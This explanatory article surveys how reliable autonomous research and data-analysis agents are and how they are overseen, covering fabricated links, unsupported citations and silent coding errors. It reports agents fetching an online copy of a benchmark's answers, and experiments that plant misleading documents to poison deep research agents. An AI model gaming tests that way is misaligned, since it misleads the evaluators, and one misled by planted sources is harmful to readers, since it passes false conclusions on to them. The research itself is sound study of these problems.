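# Autonomous AI agents in research and data analysis: how reliable they are and how they are overseen

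## What research agents do and where people can check them

A research agent is a computer program that takes a question from a person, works on it over many steps and returns a finished answer, usually a written report. It is built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can also search the web, open pages, download files, and write and run analysis code. People use research agents to gather evidence on a policy, review a literature or analyse a dataset, and they can leave the program alone while it works. If the agent makes a mistake partway through, the reader sees the result in a tidy report but not the step where it went wrong.

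### The agent loop and the harness

All agents run on the same loop. The model reads the task and chooses an action, such as a search query or a few lines of code. Software carries out the action and returns the result as text. The model reads the result, chooses the next action, and continues until it produces a final answer. The run's log is the full record of the actions, the outputs and the model's written reasoning.

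Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of agents for data work, write the loop as a sequence. The agent starts from a task and some data, and the run unfolds as

$$(a_1, o_1, D_1), (a_2, o_2, D_2), \ldots, (a_n, o_n, D_n), R$$

where $a_i$ is the action at step $i$, $o_i$ is the observation that comes back, $D_i$ is the state of the data after the action, and $R$ is the finished product. The history of earlier steps shapes each new action, so a wrong belief from step 3 can still be at work in step 30. The observation $o_i$ is also only a partial view of $D_i$. An agent that deletes a thousand rows from a table may see nothing afterwards except the first five rows of what remains.

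The model only writes requests. The software around it, which researchers call the harness or scaffold, runs the requested commands and returns the output to the model. The harness also supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions, and it can require the agent to run a check before finishing, so a test score reflects both the model and the harness. Zhou and colleagues divide the harness's job into perception (finding out what the data contain), planning, execution, verification and repair, and the agent moves back and forth among these stages as needed.

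Agents do two broad kinds of research work. In online research, a deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a report citing published sources, and a patient reader can open every link. In data analysis, the agent writes and runs code on a dataset. The resulting numbers may not exist anywhere else, so someone has to read the code or run it again to check them. Many questions need both kinds of work.

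### An invented run

Suppose an officer in a city's transport department asks an agent whether the lower speed limits the city introduced in 2021 reduced road injuries, and then goes to lunch.

The agent first looks for sources. It finds a web page that credits lower speed limits elsewhere with a 20% fall in collisions, but it records the figure as a fall in injuries. The link works and the number is on the page, so only someone who reads the passage will notice the error.

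Next, the agent downloads the city's injury records for 2016 to 2024. The 2024 data are provisional, and a quarter of that year's reports have yet to arrive. A separate document explains this, but the agent does not open it. The file loads without errors, and the injury count for 2024 looks very low.

The agent then cleans the data by dropping every record without map coordinates, which makes sense when the analysis compares streets. But the police changed their form in 2022 and stopped recording coordinates for minor injuries, so the cleaning removes far more cases after the new limits than before them. Counting the deleted rows by year would reveal the problem in seconds.

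Now the agent fits a model that compares streets with the new limit and streets without it. The city had chosen the streets with the worst recent injury figures, and an unusually bad year tends to precede a more ordinary one whatever the speed limit. The model credits the whole fall to the policy. (Competent analysts could defend several other models for the same data, and those would give different answers.)

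The last step is the report. The agent's final model estimated the fall at 11%, but the report gives 18%, which came from an earlier version that counted some injuries twice.

A silent error is a mistake that produces a plausible result without a crash or warning. Zhou and colleagues consider silent errors an especially dangerous class of failure in data analysis. They also note that even when a program does stop with an error message, the message often describes a late symptom and gives little indication of which earlier step was at fault.

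The 18% figure is also a misattribution, which means a real number reported as the result of the wrong run. If the modelling software had never installed, so that no model ran, and the report had still announced a fall of 11%, that would be fabrication, which means reporting a result that the agent never produced. Neither word implies an intention to deceive. Both are faults in the report's provenance, the traceable link from a reported number to the work behind it, and a checker can find them by comparing the report with the log. That comparison would not reveal the mistake in the choice of streets, because the log and the report agree even though the analysis is wrong. Finding that mistake takes someone who knows how the city picked the streets.

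### Degrees of supervision

How much of this the officer could catch depends on when she looks. If she has to approve each step, she sees the command that deletes the rows before it runs. But she is interrupted fifty times, and by the thirtieth she may be approving steps without reading them. With checkpoints, the agent stops only at a few points, such as after the plan, after the cleaning and before the report. This takes much less of her time, and she could catch the missing injuries after the cleaning if she asks for the row counts. If she reviews only the final report, she can open the citations and judge whether the conclusion is believable, but she learns about the deleted rows only if the report mentions them. If nobody reviews the work, the report goes straight into a briefing or another program.

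Published scales of autonomy divide the range slightly differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission, and the paper lists preventing "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open problem. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the same five levels and traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. These scales describe only what the user does during the run, which is incomplete for research because an observer who spends a day on the finished report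 is at the same level as one who forwards it unread.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* puts The AI Scientist, a system that automates research, at the observer level, where the agent plans and executes everything. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a person normally still sets the question, grants access to the data and reads the result. The phrase "without human oversight" can therefore mislead, since in practice it means that nobody checks the steps in between. Even then, the log usually survives for later inspection, and monitoring software may track the run.

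### What "reliable" means

The usual measure of an agent is accuracy, the share of tasks it gets right. But two agents with 80% accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. If one always fails on the same fifth of tasks, its user can learn not to give it those tasks, while the other might fail on any task. To measure such differences, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields and split them into twelve metrics.

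Consistency measures whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The score for outcomes is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all of five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. Other consistency metrics compare the actions the agent takes and the resources it uses across runs.

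Robustness is how much of an agent's accuracy remains after a disturbance, such as a failed tool, a date in a new format, or a reworded instruction. Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence and has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that claimed 80% confidence on every task could be perfectly calibrated and still give its user no idea which reports to check. The study defines safety narrowly as how often an agent breaks a task's rules and how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster.

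The team tested fifteen models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. OpenAI's were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5. Google's were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and Anthropic's were Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents to rate their own confidence.

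Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The figures below come from the team's website, from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
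| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |

The team built its reliability metrics to be independent of accuracy, so a reliability of 0.84 does not mean that the agent is right 84% of the time. An agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest agent answers 12.9% of the questions correctly and still has a reliability of 0.69. Because reliability starts so high, it has less room to rise than accuracy, and it is fairer to compare how much the distance from a perfect score shrank for each. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, that distance on GAIA fell by about 61% for accuracy and about 38% for reliability. On τ-bench both fell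 by roughly half. For these two models, reliability therefore lagged behind accuracy only on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks are closer to research.

The predictability results are more worrying for anyone with limited time to review. Calibration, or how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it succeeds, has improved noticeably in recent models. But discrimination, or how well that confidence separates the tasks an agent gets right from those it gets wrong, has not improved on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

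The team used one harness per benchmark, and GAIA grades a short answer against a key, which is very different from judging a report. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team also found many cases in which an agent went straight to an online copy of GAIA's answers, and blocked known copies for the final version. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the preprint, that although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, it may not be improving slowly. A straight-line projection would bring agents to full reliability in three years, but they do not believe it because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

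Rabanser and colleagues also argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Research reports don't fit neatly into either category, because a person reads them but is unlikely to catch an error in the data-cleaning code from the report alone.

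### How errors compound over a long run

Long runs raise the stakes because small error rates add up. Suppose a run has 50 steps, each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent of one another and nothing ever gets repaired. The share of runs without any error is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

or about 36%. At 99% per step it would be about 61%. Put the other way round, the chance of a clean run drops below one half at 35 steps with 98% accuracy, and at 69 steps with 99%, the example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws the hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic: once a model is already good, a tiny gain per step greatly lengthens the tasks it can finish.

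Real runs don't meet these assumptions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The best evidence on how real runs depart from the assumptions comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In that study, human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis.

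Agents can repair their mistakes, so real runs succeed more often than the formula predicts. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where agents can see from a failing test that something is wrong, and 19% in computer use, where such feedback is scarcer.

Dependence between errors can make runs less or more reliable. In software engineering, the step after a correct step was wrong 3.0% of the time, and the step after a wrong one 40.4% of the time. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of that jump may reflect hard tasks, on which every step is risky, but in either case an error is a sign that the next step is more likely to be wrong. So a run that seems to have a 98% chance of getting each step right can fail badly after one error. Clustering also leaves more runs free of errors. If the software engineering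 figures held for every run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong over time. At that rate, about 22% of 50-step runs would have no errors, compared with under 9% if errors were independent.

Data analysis provides little of the feedback that helps programmers find and fix mistakes. In the 102 biological runs, agents tended to miss their mistakes and leave them unfixed, though the sample is small and the annotators marked only the first mistake in each run. Checking only the end of a log would also miss many failures, since the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs.

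## Audits of sources in reports from online research

Citations are the easiest part of an agent's work for an outsider to check. Auditors have tested thousands of links from finished reports. Newer studies examine the searches and notes that came before the report.

### How a deep research agent produces a cited report

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep research agent as working in rounds of planning, searching and summarising. The agent breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. A search engine returns pages, the model takes notes on them, and the agent uses the notes to plan the next round of queries. The report is the last of these summaries, so much of it is based on notes rather than on the pages themselves.

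Many systems split the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three such open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher condenses the pages, a researcher turns these summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A claim and its citation must stay intact through every rewriting, which Hirsch and colleagues compare to a game of telephone.

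A citation can fail in three ways: the cited page may never have existed, it may not support the claim, or it may support the claim but be a poor source, such as an anonymous forum post or an inaccurate summary. A program can check whether the page exists in a second, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading it, and judging the source requires some knowledge of the subject.

### Links to pages that never existed

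Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses cited in reports work. Two deep research agents and eight chatbots with web search wrote the reports in answer to the 100 questions in the DeepResearch Bench test set. A program requested each address and counted it as dead if the server failed to respond or returned any error code except the one that publishers' sites often send to automated visitors.

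For each dead link, the program then checked whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had ever saved a copy. Rao and colleagues classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, because the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had no copy from any date, meaning that the model had probably invented the link.

| System | Links | Dead | Dead and never archived |
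|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
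| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The paper's statement that models fabricate 3 to 13% of the addresses they cite is based on the last column. Rao and colleagues call these rates conservative lower bounds, but their method makes that doubtful. It counts a real page as fabricated if the page has gone offline and the archive never visited it, which raises the rates. The team also excluded pages that block automated visitors, but this can't have removed many fabricated addresses. When they opened a sample of such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live or behind a paywall or similar barrier. It is safer to treat the rates as estimates that could be too high or too low.

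The four GPT-4 models in the table are the clearest case of invented links. Together they produced roughly 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If ordinary web decay had caused this, at least a few of the pages would have been archived. These models probably wrote some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, though Rao and colleagues could not confirm this without access to the systems' internals.

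The paper also concludes that deep research agents invent links more often than chatbots with search, at rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But it covers only two such agents, and Gemini's supplied almost three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight chatbots. The gap is therefore some evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, but very little about deep research agents in general.

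All ten of these systems are now old. A second test used somewhat newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. The share of links that were dead was 8.5% for GPT-5.1, 9.4% for Claude and 4.2% for Gemini. For the three combined, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and Claude's reached 17.4% in health care. Rao and colleagues took the links from the search tools' own records, where a dead link may only mean that the search index was out of date, so these figures don't measure how often the models invented links.

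Dead links are at least easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests an address and looks it up in the archive, and let them revise their answers to 435 of the questions. Confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The program could not classify another 10 to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access. In a separate sample of unclassified links, 11% were dead, so the true rates after revision are probably one or two percentage points higher. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the same check but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, in some cases for as many as 14 rounds.

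The program tests only whether a page exists, so a model that replaces a dead link with a live one passes even if the new page is unrelated to the claim.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, tested agents on the same 100 questions after experts had rewritten them with detailed requirements. Citation accuracy, the share of citations that support the claim they accompany, was 66% for OpenAI's o3 deep research agent, 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 5% for Perplexity's. Rao and colleagues reported scores between 78% and 94% on the original, shorter questions. The two ranges cover different sets of systems, but Zhang's team also attributes the low scores to the new questions' stricter demands. If that is right, citation scores from simple benchmarks will overstate how accurately an agent cites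 sources on demanding assignments.

To find where support was lost, which these scores don't show, Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with the input it had received. They distinguish four errors. A sentence is a hallucination if nothing in the agent's input fully supports it. It shows "uncited input reliance" if its support comes from a note without a citation. It is an uncited output if the agent had cited material but dropped the citation, and it has insufficient citations if the agent kept only some of the sources the sentence needs.

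In a sample of sentences from runs on 20 questions, agents that condensed a single page made fewer errors than agents that combined several. The error rate for single-page summaries was 0.9% in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, the highest in that group. In AI-Q, 62.0% of the sentences that summarised a whole set of search results had an error, as did 70.8% of the researcher agent's sentences. TrajectoryKit, which ran entirely on a small model, had errors in 92.5% of its orchestrator's sentences.

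AI-Q's orchestrator had a lower error rate (30.9%) than its researcher, but 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports started with the orchestrator. This is possible because much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report. Only about 31% of those orchestrator errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation faults, where the material supported the claim but the reader had no way to find that support. A low support score therefore doesn't mean that all the unsupported claims are false.

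Hirsch and colleagues recovered some of the loss by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it raw excerpts in place of the researcher's notes. The share of claims with full support rose by 5%. Their grader was a language model, GPT-5 mini, which matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 test sentences. With that much error, the large differences between components can still hold, but small ones may not be reliable.

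### Following an error through the search

Zhan and colleagues audited the entire search, including the plans and intermediate notes. They sort errors into four types, and the transport officer's agent can be made to commit all of them. (The case is still invented.)

The agent's first mistake was to record a 20% fall in collisions as a fall in injuries. This is a grounding hallucination, a claim that the retrieved sources do not support. Zhan and colleagues call such a claim fabrication if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and misattribution if the cited page does not support it but another retrieved page does. Both terms have different meanings when they describe results of an agent's own code.

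The agent then searches for reasons why lower limits cut injuries by a fifth. This is propagation, an action built on an earlier false claim. The agent finds several news articles about large reductions in collisions and one official evaluation that counts injuries separately and shows a much smaller fall. It uses the articles and ignores the evaluation, which is a noise-induced hallucination because the agent had useful evidence and did not use it. The officer had also asked for cities of similar size, but the agent never included that condition in a query. This is an intent hallucination, in which an agent drops a condition or drifts from the request.

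The finished report states that injuries in comparable cities fell by a fifth.

To measure all this, Zhan and colleagues split each run into single claims and single actions. Grounding is a simple share,

$$H_G = \frac{\text{fabricated claims} + \text{misattributed claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Neglected evidence is harder to count. Their program groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. Each group $c$ that the agent ignored adds a penalty

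$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$$

where $S_c$ is the size of the group, $R_c$ its rank (1 is the most relevant) and $N_c$ the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent did use. The penalty is therefore large when an agent skips a big, relevant group in favour of weaker material. Dividing the total by an approximate worst case gives a score between 0 and 1.

Zhan and colleagues chose their test questions to provoke errors. They ran two open-source agents on a pool of candidate questions, kept the 75 that produced the most hallucination, and added 25 questions altered so that no correct answer exists. The results therefore show how agents fail on hard material, but not how often an ordinary report is wrong.

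| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence (score) | Conditions dropped | Actions off the request | Actions built on earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
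| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The gaps are there because Grok's website does not display its plans. A single ranking of the six agents would hide most of the differences between them. Four have almost the same total for grounding errors, 22 to 23% of claims, but the mix of errors differs. OpenAI's agent fabricated more and misattributed less than Perplexity's. Salesforce's open-source agent scored best on neglected evidence, probably because it retrieved less evidence, but it dropped the most conditions.

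Half the questions had a definite correct response. For the altered questions in this half, it was to report that no answer exists. Gemini never did so, and it answered 12% of the solvable questions correctly. Salesforce's agent correctly declined 80% of the altered questions but solved none of the solvable ones, so it seems to have declined nearly everything. OpenAI's agent responded correctly to 28% of each kind. The scoring was generous, since each agent had two attempts and needed only one success.

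Zhan and colleagues stress that early mistakes lead to later ones. They linked errors that followed from one another and found that, for Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. I would not rely on that number. The first error in a chain always comes before the others, so starting errors would cluster early even if mistakes were spread evenly. The method also links two false claims when one implies the other, which can happen when an agent merely repeats itself. Fewer than 2% of actions were based on an earlier false claim, according to the more direct measure in the last column of the table.

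The evidence on which pages agents use is stronger. Agents drew mostly on pages from the early rounds of searching, even where later searches had found more relevant ones. They also favoured repetition, ignoring 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones among the most relevant quarter of topic groups. Agents would therefore be more likely to overlook the official evaluation in the invented case, which is a single document among many news articles.

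The six agents date from 2025, and newer models may do better. But when Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent, its preference for early and repeated material hardly changed in a test on 20 questions. This suggests that the preference comes at least partly from the harness.

### The DEFT taxonomy and the missing check

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* introduces the Deep Research Failure Taxonomy (DEFT), which sorts failures by the stage of work at which they appear. Zhang's team collected about 1,000 reports, had five language models propose labels for what went wrong, and worked with human experts to reduce the labels to 14 failure modes. Reasoning failures made up 28% of the total, retrieval failures 33% and report-writing failures 39%.

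The most common failure mode, at 19.0%, was what the team calls "strategic content fabrication", in which a report contains professional-looking but unsupported terms, methods or references. The word "strategic" suggests a motive, which a count of errors can't establish. Gathering too little outside information came next, at 16.3%, and misunderstanding the request accounted for 10.6%. Failure to verify, where the agent meets an important or contradictory claim and does not cross-check it, made up 8.7%. These percentages are shares of the failures found, not of the reports.

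The team concludes that agents understand their assignments fairly well but struggle to combine and verify evidence. It recommends treating retrieval as a closed loop in which the agent decides when it needs information, tracks what it has established, and must cross-check critical facts before it finishes. It recommends similar checks on the writing because so many failures appear there. Thin retrieval and confident fabrication also tended to occur together, which fits the idea that agents invent material to fill gaps in their evidence, although a correlation between labels doesn't prove it.

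The 8.7% probably understates the importance of verification. When an agent skips a check, there is no failure to label if its claim happens to be true, and a false claim may be counted as fabrication instead. Experiments that plant a false source avoid this problem because the researchers know in advance which claim the agent should have checked.

### When the source itself is wrong

Agents don't always choose good sources, even when told to. The instructions in the second test by Rao and colleagues asked for academic or scholarly sources, but 18.2% of the links collected from GPT-5.1's searches led to the discussion site Reddit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that, on subjects such as medicine, personal finance and shopping, agents often depend on a surprisingly small number of pages that the public can edit, which leaves their reports open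 to manipulation.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading documents affect reports. They wrote credible-looking documents supporting false conclusions and placed them among the search results of two open-source agents, each running on three different models, without publishing anything on the real web. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No reports were misled without a planted document, but one document misled 54.7% of reports on average, and further documents added little.

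Documents that looked authoritative misled the agents more often, while their position in the search results hardly mattered. Timing had the largest effect, with agents adopting the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document arrived before the research began and in 85.5% when it arrived just before the writing. This seems to conflict with the domino effect, which predicts that early errors do the most damage. A plausible explanation is that agents weigh an early document against everything they find afterwards, but do no further research after receiving a late one.

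The models could recognise these documents as false when asked to check them, but the agents often failed to do so during a long research task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access, including the three that ran the agents, had all identified it as misleading. Telling an agent to verify its evidence, having a second agent review the report, or doing both lowered the rate from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model and the defence. The reviewer searched the same contaminated pool, where it could find the false document again and accept it.

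The commercial Gemini Deep Research was also vulnerable. One document misled it in 27% of reports, and three documents misled it in 54%. However, that test supplied the documents through the interface for a user's own files, which an agent has some reason to trust more than a random web page.

*DRNOISE* (2026) has results for more recent models. In its 100 tasks, no truthful document states the answer outright, so the agent has to assemble it from records. In one task, the agent must identify which supplier held a valid safety certificate and also delivered three shipments on time. Each task also has a second version, which keeps all the true records and adds one ordinary-looking page that states a wrong answer outright.

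| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% |

Agents often retrieved the true records but still relied on the false page. They also searched less once they had a ready-made answer. GPT-5.4 lost 66 points in this harness and 48 in a different one. General instructions to verify reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

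Both experiments guarantee that a persuasive false page is available to the agent, so they measure what happens after exposure, not how often exposure occurs. *DRNOISE* is also harsh in one respect, because on the real web a page that answers a question directly is often right, and trusting it is reasonable when the stakes are low. But people commission research reports to have such answers checked, and the drop for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggests that newer models still have this problem.

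### What good citations leave out

An agent misled in this way can produce a report that would pass a source audit, because every link works and every cited page matches the report's claims. A report that quotes two studies correctly but draws a conclusion that follows from neither would also pass, because auditors check sentences one at a time. Source audits don't cover numbers from the agent's own analysis.

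Accurate citations and good coverage don't reliably go together. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, o3 deep research had the highest citation accuracy, 66%, but met 58% of the experts' checklist items on structure, depth and factual grounding. MiroFlow, an open-source agent, met 72% of the items on the English questions with a citation accuracy of 23%. Zhang and colleagues also note that a report can follow the correct procedure and still have unsound analysis.

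Omissions are the hardest fault to find from the report alone. The neglected-evidence score of Zhan and colleagues detects some of them, but only for pages that the agent retrieved. If the officer's agent never ran the query that would have returned a study that found no effect, the study will appear in neither the report nor the log, and only a reader who already knows the literature will notice that it is missing.

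## Tests with a known answer or a measurable score

When an agent computes a number itself, researchers have no web page to check it against. They can instead give the agent a question that somebody has already answered from the same data and compare the two answers. They can also give it a task in which a program scores every attempt, which requires no earlier answer.

### Repeating a study of 7,802 eyes

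In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) at University College London tested an agent against a published study of patients' eyesight. The study covered 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a retinal disease treated with repeated injections, and its data and code had been released. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data but withheld the paper and the code.

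They ran the model 27 times, three times for each combination of three modes and three levels of instruction. In Chat mode, the model cannot run scripts on its own. In Code, it writes files and runs programs on the user's computer, and in Cowork it may also choose the programming language and the analytical strategy. In nine runs, the agent received only the data, and it proposed research questions itself. In another nine, it received the outcomes to study, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it followed a detailed plan from the investigators.

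The analyses concern waiting times, such as how long an eye takes to reach 70 letters on a standard eye chart. Some eyes leave the records before they get there, so a plain average would mislead. A survival curve deals with this by counting, at each moment, only the eyes still under observation. The share of eyes that have not reached 70 letters by time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

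where $n_i$ is the number of eyes still waiting just before time $t_i$ and $d_i$ is the number that reach 70 letters at that time. The median is the point where the curve crosses one half. In the 17 analyses that finished, it was always 2.03 or 2.04 years.

The hazard is the rate at which eyes that have not yet reached the threshold do so, and a hazard ratio compares this rate between eyes that differ in some respect. In the published analysis, the hazard ratio for five extra letters of eyesight at the start was 1.434, so eyes with that advantage reached the threshold at a rate about 43% higher. Concordance is the share of pairs of eyes for which the model correctly predicts which eye reaches the threshold first. Guessing would score 0.5, and the published model scored 0.749.

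### The 184 missing eyes

The published analysis counted 5,978 eyes as eligible for this outcome. All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan, and one of the three Cowork runs, counted 5,794, which is 184 fewer. Wu and colleagues traced the loss to a strict inequality in the code. A rule that uses "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" drops every case exactly on the boundary, without an error message.

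The runs took place in separate sessions, so a careful user who repeated the analysis six times would have seen the same wrong count each time and been reassured by the agreement. If each run had an independent 10% chance of making this mistake, all six would make it about once in a million tries. But the runs shared a model, a dataset and an instruction that didn't specify the boundary, and they interpreted the instruction in the same way. A majority vote among the nine runs would have chosen the wrong count by seven to two. Repeating a run can expose random errors, but it offers little protection against errors the model makes consistently.

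The missing eyes were 3% of the group, and leaving them out barely changed the median and the hazard ratio, so nobody would have noticed the loss from the results. If the eyes on the boundary had differed from the rest, the same line of code could have changed the conclusion.

The instructions were partly to blame, since the outcome definitions came from the published abstract and the agents never saw the methods section. When the investigators' plan specified who was eligible, seven of the eight completed runs counted 5,978 eyes and the eighth counted 5,809. A precise plan fixes this kind of error, as long as its author knows the boundary matters.

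### Good plans and faulty code

In their plan, the investigators also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the hazard model, and explained why. An eye that takes longer to improve tends to receive more injections, so the count is partly a result of the waiting time that the hazard model is supposed to explain. Every run that adopted the plan's data layout included the count anyway. Four of the eight completed runs produced a hazard ratio between 1.22 and 1.26, well below the published 1.434. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI models reproduce a pattern shown in a plan more reliably than they follow an instruction to omit something.

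This layout splits each eye's follow-up into intervals so that the model can use values that change over time. One Cowork run wrote this step in Python, although the published code was in R, and made the intervals too short. It produced 83,088 rows where the published analysis had 35,949, and the model's concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Few people would look for a mistake that makes their model appear more accurate, and only the number of rows could have raised suspicion.

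In the runs where the agent wrote its own plan, the quality of the plan was a poor guide to the code that followed.

| Run | Plan | Eyes counted | Hazard ratio per 5 letters | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Chat 1 | Most precise | 5,794 | Crashed | 0.700 (rerun) |
| Chat 2 and 3, Code 1 to 3 | Mixed | 5,794 | About 1.44 | 0.749 |
| Cowork 1 | Least specific | 5,978 | 1.427 | n/a |
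| Cowork 2 | Most detailed | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Cowork 3 | Moderate | 5,794 | 1.427 | n/a |

The plan in Chat 1 called for eyesight as a continuous measure, but the code treated it as a set of categories and crashed. Cowork 2 excluded the injection count in its plan and included it in its code. Cowork 1 had the vaguest plan and the best count of eyes. Nine plans are too few to show that planning and coding are unrelated, but they do show that a reviewer who approves a plan has not checked the analysis. (The five runs in the third row reported a ratio of 1.075 for a single letter, which is the same finding in a unit that clinicians rarely use.)

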